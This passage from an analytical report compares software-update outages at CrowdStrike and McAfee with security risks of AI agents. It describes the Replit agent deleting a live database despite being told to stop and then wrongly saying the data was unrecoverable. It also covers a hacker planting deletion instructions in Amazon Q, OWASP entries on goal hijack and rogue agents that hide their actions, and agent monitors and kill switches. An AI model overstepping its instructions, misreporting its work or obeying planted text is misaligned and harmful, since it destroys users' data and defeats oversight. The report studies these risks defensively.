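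CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, installs a program called a sensor on customers' computers to watch for signs of attack. On Windows, part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where a fault crashes the whole machine instead of one application. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and some American emergency call centres stopped working.

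CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains the fault. In February the company had released a sensor that could look for attacks on the channels Windows programs use to exchange messages. Its engineers would write the detection rules later and send them separately. The sensor's definitions file allowed each rule to test 21 values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.

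Wildcards kept the mismatch hidden for almost five months. A wildcard in a field matches any value, so the sensor never needs to read that value. The company's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field, and so did the first rules it sent to customers. On 19 July, it released a rule that required a specific value in that field. The program that checks rules before release was also written for 21 values, so it passed the rule. The sensors then tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20, read memory beyond the end of the list and crashed Windows.

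A bounds check, which compares the position a program tries to read with the length of the list, would have prevented the crash. CrowdStrike added one within six days, so the effort required does not explain why it was missing. The sensor's machine-learning models were not involved in the failure, but the failure resembles the depot agent's trouble with blank stock fields, because in both cases the software received an ordinary-looking record that its builders had never tested.

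### Why the update skipped the stages

CrowdStrike already released its code in stages, but not its detection rules. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes how each new sensor version went first to the company's own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a September 2024 hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives that the company issued 10 to 12 detection-rule updates a day and sent each one to all customers in a single session. It had not treated these updates as code because they contained only configuration data.

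This is some of the clearest evidence for the hypothesis, because the company, the product and the customers were the same on both routes. The slow-moving code had an internal safeguard that the part designed to keep up with attackers lacked. Almost two dozen former employees also told the news site Semafor that CrowdStrike put speed ahead of quality. In written answers to the committee, the company denied that its staff faced rushed deadlines or that poor quality control had caused the outage.

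But companies make the same mistake when they aren't trying to stop attackers. In June 2025 much of Google's cloud service failed after a change to its rules on customers' usage limits. Google had released the underlying code region by region, but the new rule spread around the world within seconds, and it contained blank fields that the code could not handle. Engineers in many industries seem to trust data more than code. The focus on attackers probably made this habit more dangerous at CrowdStrike, because it gave the company a reason to send out new data a dozen times a day.

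### What CrowdStrike changed

The company's report lists a fix for each of its six findings:

- A check, in use from 27 July, that a new sensor supplies as many values as its rules expect.
- The bounds check and the missing 21st value, which CrowdStrike planned to add to all affected sensor versions by 9 August.
- A stricter checking program for new rules, due by 19 August.
- Tests that put a specific demand in every field.
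- A trial of every new rule before release, where previously only the first rule of each type had one.
- Release of rules in stages, or "rings", with a pause after each ring and a way to withdraw a bad rule. Customers can also choose when they receive rules.

CrowdStrike also hired two outside firms to review its code. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) reported that sensors could now detect repeated crashes and recover without help, and that customers could lock their systems to a particular set of rules.

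Most of the evidence that these changes have held comes from CrowdStrike itself. No second outage of this size appears to have followed, and one would be hard to hide, but the old process had also worked for about a decade. At 11 updates a day, it would have sent out roughly 40,000 before the disaster. The same pace since then gives about 9,500. If each update still had one chance in 40,000 of causing such a crash, the chance of getting this far without another would be

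e^(−9,500/40,000) ≈ 79%

The clean record is therefore weak evidence of improvement. The design of the new process is better evidence, because it limits the damage even when a bad rule passes every test. If the first ring had held 1% of the affected machines, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

### McAfee's update of 2010

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released an update meant to catch a virus called Wecorl. The update also flagged svchost.exe, a file Windows XP needs to run, and the antivirus software quarantined it. Computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly. Infosecurity Magazine's *McAfee blames QA process change for faulty update* mentions reports that this happened to 50,000 PCs at one large American company.

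McAfee never gave a total for the number of machines affected. According to IEEE Spectrum's *McAfee To Pay Reasonable Expenses For Fixing Last Week's False Positive Gaffe*, the company said the problem affected less than half of one per cent of its business customers, while some outsiders guessed as many as 300,000 machines. The two figures are compatible, since McAfee had 60 million business users and half of one per cent of that is 300,000. At an outside estimate of 30 minutes' work per machine, repairing 300,000 machines would have taken 150,000 hours.

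McAfee blamed a recent change to its testing environment. According to *Follow-up* (Jason, 2010), a customer's account of a briefing by a McAfee engineer, an employee had altered the test setup to match the systems of a government defence customer, and nobody changed it back. If this second-hand account is right, work for a sponsor focused on enemies accidentally removed a safeguard that protected everyone else. McAfee also had no quick way to recall the update once it had spread.

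McAfee promised three rounds of testing, automatic controls on changes to the test setup, outside audits and better protection for critical system files. IEEE Spectrum thought McAfee had made similar promises after a mistake in 2008.

Fourteen years after McAfee's faulty update, CrowdStrike made the same mistakes. Its tests left out the condition that triggered the failure, and it sent a bad update to customers without a staged rollout. CrowdStrike withdrew its update faster, in 78 minutes, but this did not fix computers that had already crashed. The company probably knew about the earlier failure, because its co-founder and chief executive, George Kurtz, was McAfee's chief technology officer in 2010.

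Symantec had learned more from an earlier outage. Representative Eric Swalwell reminded the House hearing that the company crashed its customers' computers in 2007 and afterwards released updates gradually, added automatic recovery and removed code from the kernel. Meyers said he did not believe it was an industry standard to treat detection rules as code, whereas heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* maintains that phased releases were already customary. Symantec's example supports the critics, but one company's practice doesn't establish an industry standard. Euronews (2025) mentions a later outage at the security company SentinelOne, where a software flaw deleted network connections that its own programs needed.

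### The case for speed

Safety was also an argument for speed, because criminals can use a new attack on a company's customers while the company tests a rule against it. CrowdStrike modelled its work on the "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act), a method from military combat, and Meyers told Congress that threats sometimes change minute by minute. The press also pushed for speed. eWeek's *Time for the Anti-virus Business to Talk Testing*, a column about an earlier McAfee mistake, acknowledges having criticised companies for slow updates and warns that they can also release them too quickly.

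In July 2024, however, a short delay would have done little harm. The faulty rule was meant to collect data on possible new attack techniques, not to block an attack already under way. It also crashed computers almost immediately, so running it for an hour on the company's own machines would have exposed the fault.

Staged release works less well against slow faults. An error that grows with running time, like the one in the Patriot's clock, could pass undetected through every ring in a day. Staged release also requires some customers to update first. Jason describes one piece of advice to McAfee's customers as delaying updates to "let somebody else suffer", then asks what happens if everybody delays. CrowdStrike now suggests updating test machines early and critical systems later, and Meyers warned that customers who wait will have older information about threats.

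Kernel access involves a similar trade-off. Intruders often try to switch off security software, which can resist them better if it runs in the kernel. But kernel access also let a mistake in one program crash the whole computer, so a safeguard against attackers increased the harm from an accident, the reverse of carry-over. OODA Loop reports that in 2025 Microsoft previewed a way to run security software outside the kernel. CrowdStrike says it will adopt such features if they protect customers as well as the old ones do.

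Although the outage was an accident, officials continued to discuss it in terms of foreign attacks. At the hearing, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, quoted the head of the cyber-defence agency CISA, who had called the outage "a dress rehearsal for what China may want to do with us". The comparison is reasonable, because an attacker who took over CrowdStrike's update system could do the same damage. Releasing updates in stages would limit the harm from either an accident or an attack, so someone worried only about China would still have had a reason to pay for it.

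### The risk lists that guide buyers

Companies that want to protect their AI systems often start from a published list of risks. The best-known lists come from OWASP, a nonprofit that has ranked common software flaws for more than two decades. Its 2025 list for language models starts with prompt injection and consists mostly of attacks, leaks and tampering. It also includes two risks that can arise without an attacker: misinformation and "excessive agency", which means giving a model more functions, permissions or independence than its task requires.

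*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, December 2025) introduced a separate list for agents. The table adds a judgement about whether each problem could affect the depot agent without an attack.

| Entry | What goes wrong | Possible with no attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack | Hidden text redirects the agent | No |
| Tool misuse | The agent uses a legitimate tool destructively | Yes |
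| Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts beyond its intended scope | Yes, if its access is too wide |
| Supply-chain flaws | Someone poisons a component the agent relies on | Rarely |
| Unexpected code execution | The agent turns ordinary language into harmful commands | Yes |
| Memory poisoning | Planted data changes later decisions | Rarely |
| Insecure messages between agents | Forged messages mislead other agents | No |
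| Cascading failures | One false signal spreads through linked systems | Yes |
| Misplaced human trust | A polished explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | Yes |
| Rogue agents | The agent conceals what it does or pursues its own course | Yes |

By this count, six of the ten entries don't require an attacker. The launch post's examples are more traditional, since five of the six incidents it names involve an attack or an exploitable flaw. The exception is the "Replit meltdown", its example of a rogue agent. Sotiropoulos and colleagues explicitly connect the rogue agent entry with misalignment.

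Security companies describe rogue agents differently when they summarize OWASP's list for customers. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* calls them "compromised or malicious", and the login company Auth0 calls them compromised. Aikido, which sells security tools for software developers, says "compromised or misaligned" and gives the example of an agent that deletes backups to save money. A customer who read only the first two might look for an intruder behind every misbehaving agent. Each summary is only a sentence or two, though, so the difference may just be loose wording.

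Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) set out a broader agenda in *AI Security Priorities*. They interviewed more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, then held a workshop to rank possible projects. A national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging AI scored highest for importance. Several others in the top ten protect model weights and other valuable parts of AI systems. But the top ten also included detailed permissions for agents (third), mathematical proof that a system cannot take certain dangerous or "unaligned" actions (ninth), and a way of managing the risks of agents throughout their use (tenth).

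"AI self-attacks," in which an AI system attacks the computers it runs on, came fifth in a separate ranking by cost-effectiveness. The subject did not make the top ten for importance, so the participants apparently saw it as an inexpensive and useful project more than an urgent one. Calling this an attack implies that the model is an adversary, which brings misalignment into security work but leaves out accidental errors such as the depot agent's order for fuel pumps.

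Some of the agenda's contributors also have a financial interest in its conclusions. Gekker and colleagues disclose that three of them work for Irregular, which sells AI security testing, and that another co-founded a company that makes tools for monitoring agents. The research organisation RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. The paper is better evidence of what specialists want to build than of which dangers cause the most harm, though the disclosed interests don't make its ranking wrong.

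### Two coding agents

Two incidents from July 2025 show how similar the damage can look with and without an attacker. In one, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies. It then wrongly said that the data could not be recovered. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically.

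That month Amazon discovered that a hacker had modified the code of its coding assistant, Amazon Q, to instruct it to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon said no customer's resources were affected.

Limits on deletion would have helped in both cases, but a filter for hostile text could have caught only the hacker's instruction. Replit's response also matters for the prediction about timing. Although the company sells tools for building software and doesn't exist to fight enemies, it too added an important internal safeguard only after something had gone wrong.

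It isn't clear that the Replit agent was misaligned in any deep sense. It may have misunderstood the situation and then given a confident wrong answer about recovery, as language models often do. But the incident gave security teams a real case of a customer losing a database without an intruder, which theoretical arguments about misalignment had not.

### What CrowdStrike sells for AI

CrowdStrike's AI products are a good test of whether the industry's threat model is getting wider, because the company has had expensive experience of harm without an attacker. *CrowdStrike's 5 Biggest Moves At Fal.Con 2026 Europe* (Alspach, 2026) describes five offerings that the company announced in November. Two depend on acquisitions that CrowdStrike expects to complete by the end of January 2027: Dreadnode, which makes automated security tests for AI, and Fiddler, which makes software that records what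 agents do and why.

| Offering | Prompt injection | Data leaks | Model tampering | Excessive permissions | Harm with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch | Can halt a hijacked agent | Not stated | Can halt a compromised agent | Not stated | Can halt an agent that strays from its task |
| Agent Insider Threat Detection | If behaviour changes | Not stated | If behaviour changes | Not stated | If behaviour changes |
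| Falcon Observe, based on Fiddler | Records the agent's actions | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Records the agent's actions |
| Dreadnode's tests | Probably | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No, the tests imitate attacks |
| Agentic Adversary Emulation | Not stated | Tests routes to important assets | Not stated | May reveal some | No |

Three of the five could help when nobody is attacking, so the threat model has widened, at least in the company's advertising. CrowdStrike's chief product officer, AJ Shipley, said that the hardest case is an agent that behaves abnormally without breaking a rule. But the detector looks for departures from an agent's normal behaviour, so, like the insider threat programmes, it is weak at catching faults that were there from the start.

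The reported prices don't suggest neglect of internal failures either. Alspach cites The Wall Street Journal's figures of about $400 million for Fiddler, whose product records all of an agent's behaviour, and $95 million for Dreadnode, which imitates attackers. But a purchase price also reflects a company's staff, customers and technology, so it is a poor measure of what the buyer will spend on each kind of danger.

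Product announcements do not give the share of harmful actions a product stops, the number of false alarms or how many customers have switched it on. "Not stated" may only mean that another CrowdStrike product covers that danger. One company cannot represent the industry, and CrowdStrike's marketing may stress attackers because its customers have to focus on them, as they will under the Pentagon's planned security rules for AI contractors. A buyer would learn more from a trial, such as giving the depot agent a hundred records with blank fields and a hundred invoices with hidden instructions, then counting how many bad orders the product stops in each group.

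The kill switch also creates a danger. A person decides when to use it, and can stop a single agent or all of a customer's AI at once. If a faulty update triggered a full stop, thousands of companies could lose their agents at the same time, and some of those agents may by then be running hospitals' schedules or airlines' bookings. CrowdStrike therefore has at least as much reason to release kill switch changes in stages as it had to release the rule that failed in July 2024 that way.
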